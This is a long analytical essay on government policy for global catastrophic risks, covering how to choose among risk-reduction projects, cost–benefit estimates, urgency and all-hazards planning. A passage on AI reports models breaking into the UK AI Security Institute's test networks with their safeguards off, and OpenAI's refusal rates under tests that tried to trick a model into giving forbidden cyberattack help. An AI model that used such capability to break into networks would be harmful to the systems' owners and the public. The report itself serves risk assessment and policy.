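B = 1 / (1 − w)^(η − 1) − 1

K = 1 / (1 − τ)^(η − 1) − 1

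Every possible set of catastrophes to avert then has a score:

V = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

The sum and the product cover only the catastrophes in the set. Doing nothing gives a V of 1, and the best plan is the set with the highest V. Because benefits add while costs multiply, adding a project raises V only if its ratio of benefit to cost, B/K, is greater than 1 plus the combined benefits of everything else in the plan. Each project added therefore raises the ratio that the next one must exceed.

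This makes it risky to choose projects one after another. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes and η = 2. Averting the first is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Averting the second or the third is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. The formula gives these scores:

| Catastrophes averted | Score (V) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
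| All three | 1.37 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

A government that began with the best single project would avert the first catastrophe, then one of the others, and stop at 1.39. It would miss the best plan, which does not avert the first catastrophe.

Ranking projects by their ratio of benefit to cost (B/K) would give the right answer here, but it fails in another of their examples. One catastrophe has a benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.4, a ratio of 20, and the other has a benefit of 36 and a cost of 4, a ratio of 9. The ranking puts the first catastrophe ahead, but averting only the second is the best choice, with a score of 7.4. Averting only the first, or both, scores about 6.4.

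The same problem can arise with many small projects. Suppose society faces a long list of identical catastrophes, and averting any one of them on its own is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Society should then avert 17 of them at η = 2 and only 6 at η = 4, however long the list is.

### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven real dangers, using figures they call rough and largely illustrative. The loss column includes deaths, converted into an equivalent loss of consumption.

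| Catastrophe | Average frequency per year | Average loss | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 0.02 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only at η = 4 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only at η = 2 |
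| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only at η = 2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No |

All seven projects pass the usual test at both values of η, but the rule selects five of them at η = 2 and four at η = 4. The plan includes averting climate catastrophe only at η = 4, because such a catastrophe is rare but severe and a more risk-averse society gives more weight to the worst losses.

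The penalty for choosing the wrong set is small compared with the total gain. At η = 2, the formula implies that averting the best five is worth as much, after costs, as a permanent 28% rise in consumption, while averting all seven is worth about 27%. One per cent of consumption forever is a great deal of money, but a government that acted on ordinary cost–benefit analysis would still capture nearly all of the gain. It would lose far more if it did nothing because the choice was complicated.

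### How much depends on the inputs

The probabilities are the weakest part of the exercise. For nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck averaged two published estimates of the chance of an attack within ten years, about 50% and about 5%. At η = 2, using the lower estimate in their model reduces willingness to pay to about 1% of consumption, well below the 3% cost, while using the higher one raises it to about 15%. The disagreement over this one probability therefore matters more than any interaction between the projects. The model is probably best used as Martin and Pindyck suggest, by running it over a range of values to find out which uncertainties affect the choice.

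The results also depend on η, a parameter of the utility function. At η = 1 the interaction disappears and the usual one-at-a-time test is correct. The test is also correct if both costs and benefits are changes in the growth rate, though Martin and Pindyck think this is a less reasonable way to describe costs. When η is high enough, the best plan is to avert exactly one catastrophe. At η = 5 or above, the severity they assume for climate disasters makes the expected loss infinite, so the formula gives no answer. Martin and Pindyck regard η and the discount rate as choices for policymakers, with no single correct value.

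This model doesn't work for extinction, which would reduce consumption to zero. The utility function falls without limit there, so the model implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction. The survival arithmetic is more suitable for extinction risks, and it implies that reducing one makes reducing another more valuable. A government that faces both kinds of danger therefore can't assume that doing more about one always makes the others less worth tackling.

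Mass death short of extinction is easier to include. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, valued each life at about seven times a person's lifetime consumption, in line with studies of what people accept for taking small risks. For pandemics that occur every 50 years on average and kill about 4% of the population, they found that at η = 3 society would pay around 10% of its consumption to end the threat. About 40% of this figure comes from the background danger of deep recessions. For the United States, even a cautious estimate that excludes this background danger is around $1 trillion a year, compared with about $8 billion for the entire 2018 budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

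The value placed on a life is open to doubt at this scale. Applied to every American, it comes to about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of the next 40 years of the country's output. But when Martin and Pindyck cut the value of a life to two or three times lifetime consumption, society would still pay 4% to 9%. Including deaths also means that the simple formula for V no longer holds and a planner has to calculate welfare separately for each plan.

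Shared costs are a further difficulty. Martin and Pindyck's costs for nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism both include more surveillance and intelligence, and their costs for bioterrorism and pandemics both include the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. Counting these shared costs twice makes joint action look too expensive. Their framework can avoid this by treating two dangers that the same policy would avert as a single catastrophe. At η = 4, for example, preventing bioterrorism does not belong in the plan as a separate 3% project, but it would if the programme against nuclear terrorism also prevented bioterrorism at no extra cost.

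### What other cost–benefit studies do

Most other studies avoid the problem by considering only one risk. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) reviews two decades of this work, starting with Posner's book and Matheny's 2007 calculation that halving the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact would be worth far more than it cost. It finds that most economic models still treat hazards independently and few cover more than one risk. It also notes that Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost–benefit analysis already justifies much higher government spending, while Kemp and colleagues consider expected values an inadequate guide to extreme climate change.

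The article then estimates that halving all human-caused extinction risk for a century would add 35 to 49 years of expected human survival. It gives two conflicting ranges for the dollar value of this benefit, $1,315–1,831 trillion and $3,582–4,988 trillion, so neither is much use. A more basic problem for a budget office is that the estimate combines every human-caused danger into one annual probability, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

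Martin and Pindyck's model is limited by its assumptions that catastrophes are independent and that their frequency stays constant unless somebody pays to change it. *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016) relaxes the second assumption by letting policy change the hazards gradually as efforts accumulate, which is closer to how governments cut emissions or build up disease surveillance.

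### When lowering one risk raises another

Some measures reduce one danger and increase another. Altering bird flu viruses so that they spread between mammals can help health agencies recognize dangerous natural strains, but a laboratory accident or theft could start a pandemic. AI may involve a similar trade-off on a larger scale. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* describes a 2024 model from which Jones concludes that society should be very careful about the existential risk from AI unless the technology leads to innovations that greatly lengthen people's lives.

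Equal and opposite changes in two risks don't cancel out. Suppose a project halves the 10% extinction risk in the earlier example, to 5%, but raises the 20% risk to 25%. The chance of surviving both falls from 72% to 71.25%. The project improves that chance only if the second risk stays below about 24.2%.

Martin and Pindyck consider policies that lower two risks at once, but their algebra also works for policies that lower one risk and raise another. The benefit B is proportional to the reduction in a catastrophe's frequency, so an increase in frequency counts as a negative benefit. With their figures at η = 2, a hypothetical biodefence programme that ended bioterrorism but made major pandemics a quarter more frequent would gain 0.049 and lose 0.047, for a net benefit of about 0.002 against a cost of 0.031. A department responsible only for bioterrorism would still report a success, because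 it would not count the loss from pandemics.

### Choosing a set of projects

A budget office can ignore interactions between programmes when all those under consideration are small relative to the economy. The hypothetical emergency food programme is small in this sense, with $12 billion of benefits across three hazards in a world economy that produces more than $100 trillion a year. Adding up its benefits therefore introduces only a negligible error.

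When programmes together cost several per cent of national consumption, the government should compare whole plans. It can settle many projects quickly by rejecting any whose cost exceeds its benefit when every other danger remains, and accepting any that would be worth its cost even if every other danger had been averted. In the list of seven at η = 2, the pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, flood and storm projects all pass the second test. With those five in the plan, the climate catastrophe and earthquake projects are not worth their cost. If some projects remain undecided, a computer can score every combination, of which there are 128 for seven projects and about a million for twenty.

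The harder requirement is organizational. Before committing to any large project, the office needs the costs and benefits of all of them in the same units, including any harm that one project does in another department's field. It cannot make this comparison if ministries submit bids separately, in different years and with different assumptions about risk.

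## How urgent is action, and what does urgency require of a government?

A government that has chosen which projects to fund must also decide when to start them. Advocates of action on catastrophic risk usually say "now", but they use "urgent" to make four separate claims: the risk is already high, it is rising, preparation takes years, and a missed chance may never return. Each claim needs its own evidence and leads to different action. For example, a high but steady risk justifies a programme, but no more this year than in any other, because a year's delay means losing only a year of protection.

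### The evidence for each claim

The evidence that the risk is high consists mostly of expert estimates. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, combine three of Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that comes to 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than most scholars use.

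No such event has ever happened, so nobody can check these figures against a historical frequency. Estimates vary widely even for a single danger. Shulman and Thornley cite a range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year for a nuclear war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. They also acknowledge that the worst of the AI and pandemic risk may be more than a decade away. The estimates are therefore better evidence that the risk is high this century than that it is high now.

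Risk is rising for only some hazards. The RAND study found that total risk is rising, though not from asteroids or volcanoes. The best direct measurements of this rise come from tests of AI systems' ability to break into computer networks, which has improved within months. For nuclear war, the evidence is less direct and includes surveys of what informed people expect.

Preparation takes years when it involves treaties, factories or new institutions. WHO's member states needed more than three years just to agree on the text of a pandemic agreement. If a government needs five years to build a capacity, it has to start five years before the danger arrives, and it will rarely have a clear warning that early. Other measures are much faster, and a software company can sometimes fix a known weakness in days. Lead time is therefore a reason to hurry only with the projects that take years to complete.

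The fourth claim is true by definition for extinction, but it also applies to smaller disasters once they have begun. An outbreak whose cases double every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month, so a health ministry that could have traced the first hundred contacts soon has too many to trace. Similarly, a developer that lets anyone download an AI model can't take it back. But many other chances to act return. A country that doesn't build a food reserve this year can build one next year, provided that no eruption or war comes first.

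### Is a $400 billion programme worth its cost?

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the United States that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Even at $40 billion a year, the package is small enough relative to the American economy that the ordinary test, which assesses one project at a time, still works.

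That test needs a value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would together pay for small reductions in risk that save one life on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the value is $7 million. This is about the bottom of the range that the U.S. Department of Transportation uses, and its main figure is $11.8 million. With deliberately cautious inputs, the calculation has five steps:

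1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

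The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley estimate that 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package's benefits would exceed its cost even without counting future generations.

No programme can remove more risk than there is, so the assumed total risk of 1.85% limits the first of the five steps, although it doesn't appear in any of them. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about 5% of that total. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would be about 27%. If the true risk were ten times smaller and the package removed the same share of it, the benefit would also be ten times smaller.

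| Input or result | Cautious inputs | Larger cut in risk | Preferred inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $3.2 trillion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 8 | 20 |
| The same ratio if the risk is ten times smaller | 0.16 | 0.8 | 2 |

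With the smaller risk, the package passes only on the preferred inputs. On the cautious inputs, it would fail if the risk were half as large as Shulman and Thornley assume. They say that their estimates needn't be perfectly accurate and that it often suffices for a risk to exceed some low value, but that is true only of the preferred inputs.

The estimated cut in risk is the calculation's weakest input. To defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what is known about this one, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That judgment is an intuition, and they concede that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States and every disaster that kills fewer than 5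 billion people.

The pandemic measures are easier to defend because they could pay for themselves against outbreaks no worse than Covid-19, so the argument relies on something that has already happened. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year that the pandemic part of the package costs. Outbreaks that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent roughly one in five.

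### The UN survey of 2026

In September 2026 the United Nations published its second *Global Risk Report*, two years after the first. It draws on a survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries, from governments, international organizations, business, universities and civil society. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), they assessed 28 political, technological, economic, environmental and societal risks, rating how likely, severe and imminent each one was and how ready multilateral institutions were to handle it. They also said what helps or blocks an effective response.

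Large-scale war showed the biggest change, rising 16 places in the ranking by imminence. About 36% of respondents expected it within a year and 76% within seven years. It can have risen at most nine places in importance, because the United Nations' first *UN Global Risk Report* had already ranked it 10th. According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, war was the only risk in the top six on all four of the survey's measures: importance, imminence, links with other risks and the unreadiness of institutions.

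The UN presents these results as perceptions. The 36% is a share of respondents, not a probability, and it covers more than nuclear war. In the World Economic Forum's survey for 2026, by contrast, armed conflict between states fell from first place to second, behind economic confrontation. The UN survey is good evidence that officials and experts are more worried about war than they were in 2024, but weaker evidence of how much more likely war has become.

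Biological risks and new pandemics lost more perceived importance than any other risk. In 2024 they were among the most pressing risks in three of the seven regions, but they have since dropped out of the top ten in every region. The UN attributes the change to a shift of attention six years after Covid-19, and nothing in the survey suggests that pathogens have become less dangerous. The report warns that environmental risks that slip down the list are less visible but still as dangerous, and that issues which draw less attention often lose funding. Pandemic preparedness could easily lose funding in the same way, although its expected benefits are as large as they were in 2024.

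### Ten-year reviews and eight-month advances

The U.S. Code required the first federal assessment of global catastrophic risk by December 2023 and requires another every ten years. That may be often enough for supervolcanoes, whose average frequency won't change noticeably between assessments, but it is far too infrequent for AI.

Claude Mythos Preview beat the UK AI Security Institute's small test network in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did the same. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute concluded from this that the gains were not confined to one family of models. The institute then built harder networks. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had beaten the hardest of them.

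The institute calls this network Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive said his team had expected the test to last much longer.

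The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do to a well-guarded power company. It does show how quickly an official judgement can go out of date. The announcement about the hardest network came eight months after the first success on the easy one, and the next American assessment isn't due until December 2033.

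Harm from new AI capabilities has come after a delay. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reported that by late September there had been no rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. Two months later, the same journalist's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. These attacks are far from a global catastrophe, but their timing suggests that governments may have only a few months between a warning and the first damage.

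### What urgency requires

A government that accepts any of the four claims needs deadlines, an accountable owner, triggers agreed in advance, multi-year funding, and a set of measures that make sense under any forecast.

A deadline is more useful if it requires a capacity rather than a document. For example, a law could require the ability to test a million people a week for a new virus by a given year, followed by an exercise to check it. The American law set a deadline for a document, the RAND study, which came out in 2024, after the date in the statute. Different risks also need reviews at different intervals. An office could update its assessment of AI every few months and its assessment of asteroids every several years.

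An accountable owner is someone a legislature can question when the deadline passes. The U.S. Code comes close to naming one by making the Secretary of Homeland Security, in coordination with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, responsible for submitting the assessment to specified committees of Congress. But the duty is only to assess the risks and report on them. Unless the law also made someone answerable for the preparations, a secretary could deliver every report on time while the country remained unprepared.

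A trigger agreed in advance links a measurement to an action, so officials don't have to start debating what to do when the danger is already close. For example, the asteroid network's 1% threshold prompted warnings about 2024 YR4. AI companies have adopted triggers too. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework, and that the company delayed public access and tightened its internal controls. OpenAI also strengthened the model's refusals. In tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

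OpenAI's case shows that a threshold can change what an organization does, but the company wrote the rule, applied it and can amend it. A public trigger would need an independent body to take the measurements and a law or published plan to set the response in advance. It would also need several levels. Results on Zero Energy went from complete failure to complete success between one generation of models and the next, so a government that waited for a model to pass its hardest test would have had almost no warning. The first response should be cheap, such as notifying power companies and hospitals, because sensitive triggers often produce false alarms. More expensive or intrusive responses should require stronger evidence.

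Multi-year funding matters most for projects with high running costs. The wastewater monitoring system in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $18.4 billion to establish and another $10.4 billion a year to run. If a legislature built the system, then lost interest and stopped funding it after three years, it would have spent nearly $50 billion on a system that no longer detected anything. The UN survey suggests that such a loss of interest is likely, and 86% of its respondents already considered funding for risk reduction inadequate. Long commitments can also protect bad projects, so when the legislature approves the money, it should also set conditions for ending the project.

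The safest measures to start with are those worth taking whether the pessimists or the optimists are right, such as basic computer security. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), an official warning of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, says years of cheap technology have left longstanding weaknesses in place. Fixing them would also stop ordinary criminals. The pandemic measures qualify too if they can prevent one Covid-sized outbreak in five. Underground refuges for rebuilding civilization don't qualify because they bring little benefit to people alive today, and Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay.

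### Present harms, speculation and emergency powers

Some critics think most existential risks don't warrant urgent action. According to a 2023 summary by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, they argue that the familiar risks other than nuclear war are too improbable or too distant to deserve significant resources, and that governments should concentrate on problems such as inequality and climate change. Others add that neglecting today's problems would damage the institutions a country needs in a later catastrophe.

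Policy Horizons Canada replies that a government doesn't have to give all its attention to one class of risk. This is true, but money spent on one programme is unavailable for another, so governments still have to compare them. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, their package costs about $2.2 million for each American life saved, before discounting. That is less than the $7 million or more that federal agencies are prepared to spend to save a life through road safety. If the risk were ten times smaller, the cost per life would be $22 million and the critics would have the stronger case. The dispute is therefore largely about probabilities, at least for measures that help only against the very worst events.

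Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to how researchers arrive at those probabilities. In their chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), they argue that a speculative danger can win priority because someone can tell a seemingly complete story about how it kills everyone. They especially criticize multiplying a minute probability by an enormous number of future lives, since almost any danger would then justify almost any expense. They suggest requiring a risk to meet a threshold of plausibility before it receives serious resources. The United States' strategy also rejects speculative scenarios.

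Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem of enormous numbers by counting only people whose lives the government already values in ordinary policy. They also agree that voters would never accept a policy that imposed extreme sacrifices on the present for tiny reductions in existential risk. Their AI estimate remains speculative despite the cyber tests, because breaking into a network falls far short of ending civilization. But the tests do show that evidence for a scenario can grow quickly. A sensible policy would spend modestly on research and testing while a danger is speculative, and reserve expensive measures for dangers with better evidence. A fixed rule against speculative scenarios would prevent the research that could show which of them are real.

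The democratic objection is more serious, because urgency itself might do harm. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by using emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions came to support a vast surveillance system. The threat of sudden nuclear war served to justify giving the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. A government could defend almost any measure if the danger is human extinction. Cremer and Kemp point to Nick Bostrom's discussion of worldwide real-time surveillance as a possible defence against dangerous technologies.

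They also doubt that such powers save lives, citing a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where executives used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The correlation doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, since a government with poor public services might both rely on decrees and lose more people, but it doesn't support the common assumption that stronger powers make the public safer.

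Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on policies for reducing these risks, and a wider public to approve them. An assembly would be too slow to direct the response to an outbreak, but it could help decide beforehand what should trigger a quarantine and what officials may do under it. Acting early leaves time for this deliberation. It also lets a legislature limit each emergency power to a stated purpose, require judges to review its use and set a date on which it lapses. If nobody has prepared, ministers will ask for broad powers during the crisis, when few legislators will want to refuse.

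These protections work best for emergencies that end. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI may be permanent dangers, so a government can give the same reason for keeping its emergency powers each time those powers come up for renewal. Secrecy makes that reason harder to challenge. Publishing exactly how an AI model broke into a hardened network would help attackers, so the public has to rely on a few legislators and judges with access to the evidence.

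## What does an all-hazards approach cover, and what does it leave out?

Some measures worth starting early, such as stockpiles and backup communications, would help in many kinds of disaster. They are the core of the all-hazards approach, in which planners prepare once for each task that many hazards create, such as warning the public or feeding people who have lost their homes. The name is slightly misleading, because nobody plans for every hazard.

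### From civil defence to planning by function

American emergency planning grew out of preparation for enemy attack. CNA (2026), an American research organization, describes the Federal Civil Defense Administration's "Duck and Cover" campaign, which taught children to shield themselves from a nuclear blast. But floods and storms were far more common than attacks, and responding to them required many of the same sirens, shelters and volunteers. *Emergency Management References*, a reading list from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), includes a 1972 civil defence report titled *Civil Preparedness – A New Dual Mission*, in which the second mission was preparing for peacetime disasters.

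State governors took the idea further in 1979, when the National Governors' Association published *Comprehensive emergency management*, a guide to running a single system for all emergencies. Comprehensive emergency management has four phases: mitigation (reducing the damage in advance), preparedness, response and recovery. FEMA, founded the same year, issued guidance in 1983 for what it called an Integrated Emergency Management System.

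Sociologists supplied much of the reasoning behind the all-hazards approach. *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications* (1991), from the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, questioned the habit of sorting disasters by physical cause and proposed treating them as social events. Quarantelli's *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena*, also from the center, gives examples of what disasters have in common. More than 68 fire departments turned up at one airline crash, and 346 organizations at a major fire in Canada. Someone has to direct the responders, and that job is much the same after a crash as after a fire.

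A plan written on this principle has a chapter for each function. The chapter on warning, for example, specifies who can issue an alert, through which channels, and how to reach people when the power is out. Short appendices add details specific to one hazard, such as the river level that should trigger a flood alert. FEMA's 1996 all-hazards guidance used this structure. According to Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, the guidance drew on the lessons of Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Midwest floods of 1993, and remained the definitive work for the next 12 years.

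In 2011 a presidential directive moved federal planning from functions, which are jobs such as sheltering people, to capabilities, which are measurable abilities to do those jobs. Being able to house 50,000 people within three days would be a capability. FEMA then had to report every year on the country's progress in 31 "core capabilities". The European Union has since made the all-hazards approach a principle of its own preparedness policy.

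### Extending the approach to global catastrophes

None of this work focused mainly on global catastrophes. Sepasspour's 2023 report was the first to apply the all-hazards framework to them, and it extended the framework well beyond emergency planning. His overarching policies cover governing, understanding, preventing, preparing for, responding to, communicating about and collaborating on the risks. A traditional all-hazards plan would include preparation, response and communication, but rarely efforts to reduce a driver of risk such as great-power rivalry.

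Cross-cutting policies start from an existing field of government, such as health. Some change several risks, while others change none but have to allow for several. A programme to build hospitals could both change risks and have to allow for them, since more isolation rooms would save lives in a pandemic, and the buildings would need their own power in case the grid failed.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler et al., 2026), a review of 152 documents on what makes places resilient to global catastrophes, discusses the European Union's plan to turn a significant share of its farmland organic. Organic farms usually produce less per hectare, so Europe would have less food in a nuclear winter. But farms that use little fertilizer or pesticide would keep most of their output if the factories that make these products stopped. The plan would therefore make Europe more vulnerable to one catastrophe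 and less vulnerable to another, and an agriculture ministry that considered only one of them would misjudge the plan's overall effect.

Sepasspour's framework is more useful for identifying such questions than for settling them. Its recommendations are mostly for more research, more funding for it, and closer contact between experts and officials.

### Four catastrophes and six functions

The table applies planning by function to four catastrophes: a nuclear winter, a very large eruption, an engineered pandemic and a months-long failure of the electricity grid. It draws mainly on measures that Jehn and colleagues discuss.

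| Function | Nuclear winter | Very large eruption | Engineered pandemic | Long grid failure | Shared by all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Missile detection; soot forecasts | Volcano monitoring | Disease surveillance | Solar storm forecasts; cyber monitoring | Little: only the channels for public alerts |
| Shelter | Protection from fallout and cold | Evacuation from ash and flows | Isolation; border controls | Places with heat and water | Little, and some needs conflict |
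| Food | Large stocks; foods that need little sunlight | The same | Normal sunlight, but too few workers and drivers | Less fertilizer, storage and transport | Partly: stocks and rationing |
| Medical care | Burns and radiation sickness, then malnutrition | Injuries and lung damage, then malnutrition | Vaccines, isolation wards, protective equipment | Hospitals without mains power | Partly: staff, medicines, rules on whom to treat first |
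| Power and communications | War damage; less wind and solar power | Cut cables; less wind and solar power | Too few healthy technicians | Restarting a dead grid | Mostly: generators, fuel, backup radio |
| Coordination | Defence and agriculture ministries central | Civil protection and agriculture central | Health ministry central | Energy ministry central | Mostly: chain of command, legal powers, public information |

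Warning is the most specialized function because each hazard has to be detected differently. Seismometers detect earthquakes and sequencing laboratories identify pathogens, but neither can forecast a solar storm. The warning systems for these hazards have little in common until someone has to alert the public.

Shelter is harder still, because a plan that works for one hazard can be dangerous in another. A crowded school gymnasium can protect evacuees from volcanic ash but also spread respiratory disease among them. *Evolving Disaster Response Practices during COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that evacuation centres in India, Japan and the Philippines were short of masks, disinfectant, partitions and isolation rooms during the pandemic, because disaster agencies had planned for one hazard at a time.

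The food entries in the first two columns are nearly identical because both catastrophes block sunlight. Food stocks would help in all four cases, but the amounts needed differ greatly. Three months of grain might feed a country through much of a grid failure, but a nuclear winter could last for years.

Jehn and colleagues list backup communications only as a protection against the loss of infrastructure, which seems too narrow. They also describe how the 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption cut Tonga's domestic and international cables, and a nuclear war could easily do the same to a much larger country.

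### Three layers of defence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), provide another way to look for overlap. They divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, and response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience, which they define more narrowly than emergency planners do, stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Humanity dies out only if all three layers fail:

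P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response fails) × P(resilience fails)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier layers have already failed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three hazards each have a 10% chance of getting through each of three layers of defence. Each hazard then has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, or about 0.3% for the three together. Halving the failure rate of prevention for one hazard would lower the total to 0.25%. Halving the failure rate of a resilience layer that protects against all three would lower it to 0.15%, three times the reduction. General measures are usually weaker against any one hazard than purpose-built ones, but in this example a general measure would reduce the total more if it cut the resilience layer's failure rate by more than a sixth.

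Few preventive measures work across hazards, as the RAND study's options showed. Response measures are more mixed. Halting the damage at its source takes specialized methods, such as tracing the contacts of infected people or switching off a grid before a solar storm to limit the damage, but looking after people once the damage has spread is much more general. The final layer, keeping the last survivors alive, is the most general, because they would need food, water, tools and some kind of order whatever had killed everyone else.

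*Extinction of the human species* suggests more broadly that a civilization that deals well with catastrophic threats will have more resources, better coordination and better foresight when it faces a threat of extinction. This is plausible, but nobody has a way to test it.

The final layer has the most overlap between hazards but does the least for most people. In the example, each hazard has a 1% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and only better prevention or response would lower that figure. A shared layer can also fail against every hazard at once, for example if all emergency communications depend on the same satellites. The amount of overlap therefore helps identify which measures one office could run, but it is a poor guide to dividing a government's budget.

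### How well do general measures work?

Hospitals provide some of the most direct evidence. Israel's health ministry has every hospital base its plans for chemical and biological emergencies on its plan for mass casualties, changing only what the hazard requires. Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, analysed inspections of 24 hospitals. Of the 490 items on the inspectors' checklist, 239 applied to all three kinds of emergency and each of the others applied to only one.

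Hospitals that were well prepared for one kind of emergency tended to be well prepared for the others, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Training and drills carried over best. Hospitals with good drills for a chemical emergency, for instance, also tended to be readier for an epidemic. Equipment mostly didn't carry over. Hospitals with good equipment for chemical emergencies tended to be readier only for those emergencies.

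This is moderate support at best. A correlation of 0.5 means one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of the overlap may also come from good management, since a well-run hospital is likely to do most things well. Adini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that one kind of preparation improves another. They also measured readiness by inspection rather than by patient survival in real emergencies. Evidence about whole health systems is scarcer. Bayntun (2012), in *A health system approach to all-hazards disaster management*, reviewed 143 documents and found none that evaluated such an approach.

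The review by Jehn and colleagues is the widest survey of resilience to global catastrophes. They narrowed 3,200 records from a database search to 75 relevant documents, and specialists in fields such as volcanoes and cyberattacks added another 77. The reviewers recorded every factor that a document linked to resilience, even if it was mentioned only once, and regardless of whether the support came from data, a model or theory. The review therefore shows what researchers think would help, but does not measure how much. It covers the loss of sunlight, the loss of infrastructure and biological catastrophe, but it treats climate change only as a complication and does not assess advanced AI as a hazard in its own right.

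Their summary lists 25 factors, of which 11 are relevant to all three types of catastrophe. One is being a remote island, which no policy can change. Six concern government and society, such as low corruption, low inequality and social trust. The other four are a large industrial base, food stocks, stocks of fuel and medicine, and emergency plans for global catastrophes. An emergency agency could manage the stocks and write the plans, but it has no control over inequality or the health of a democracy. By this count, most of these 11 general protections are outside the reach of all-hazards planning as emergency agencies practise it.

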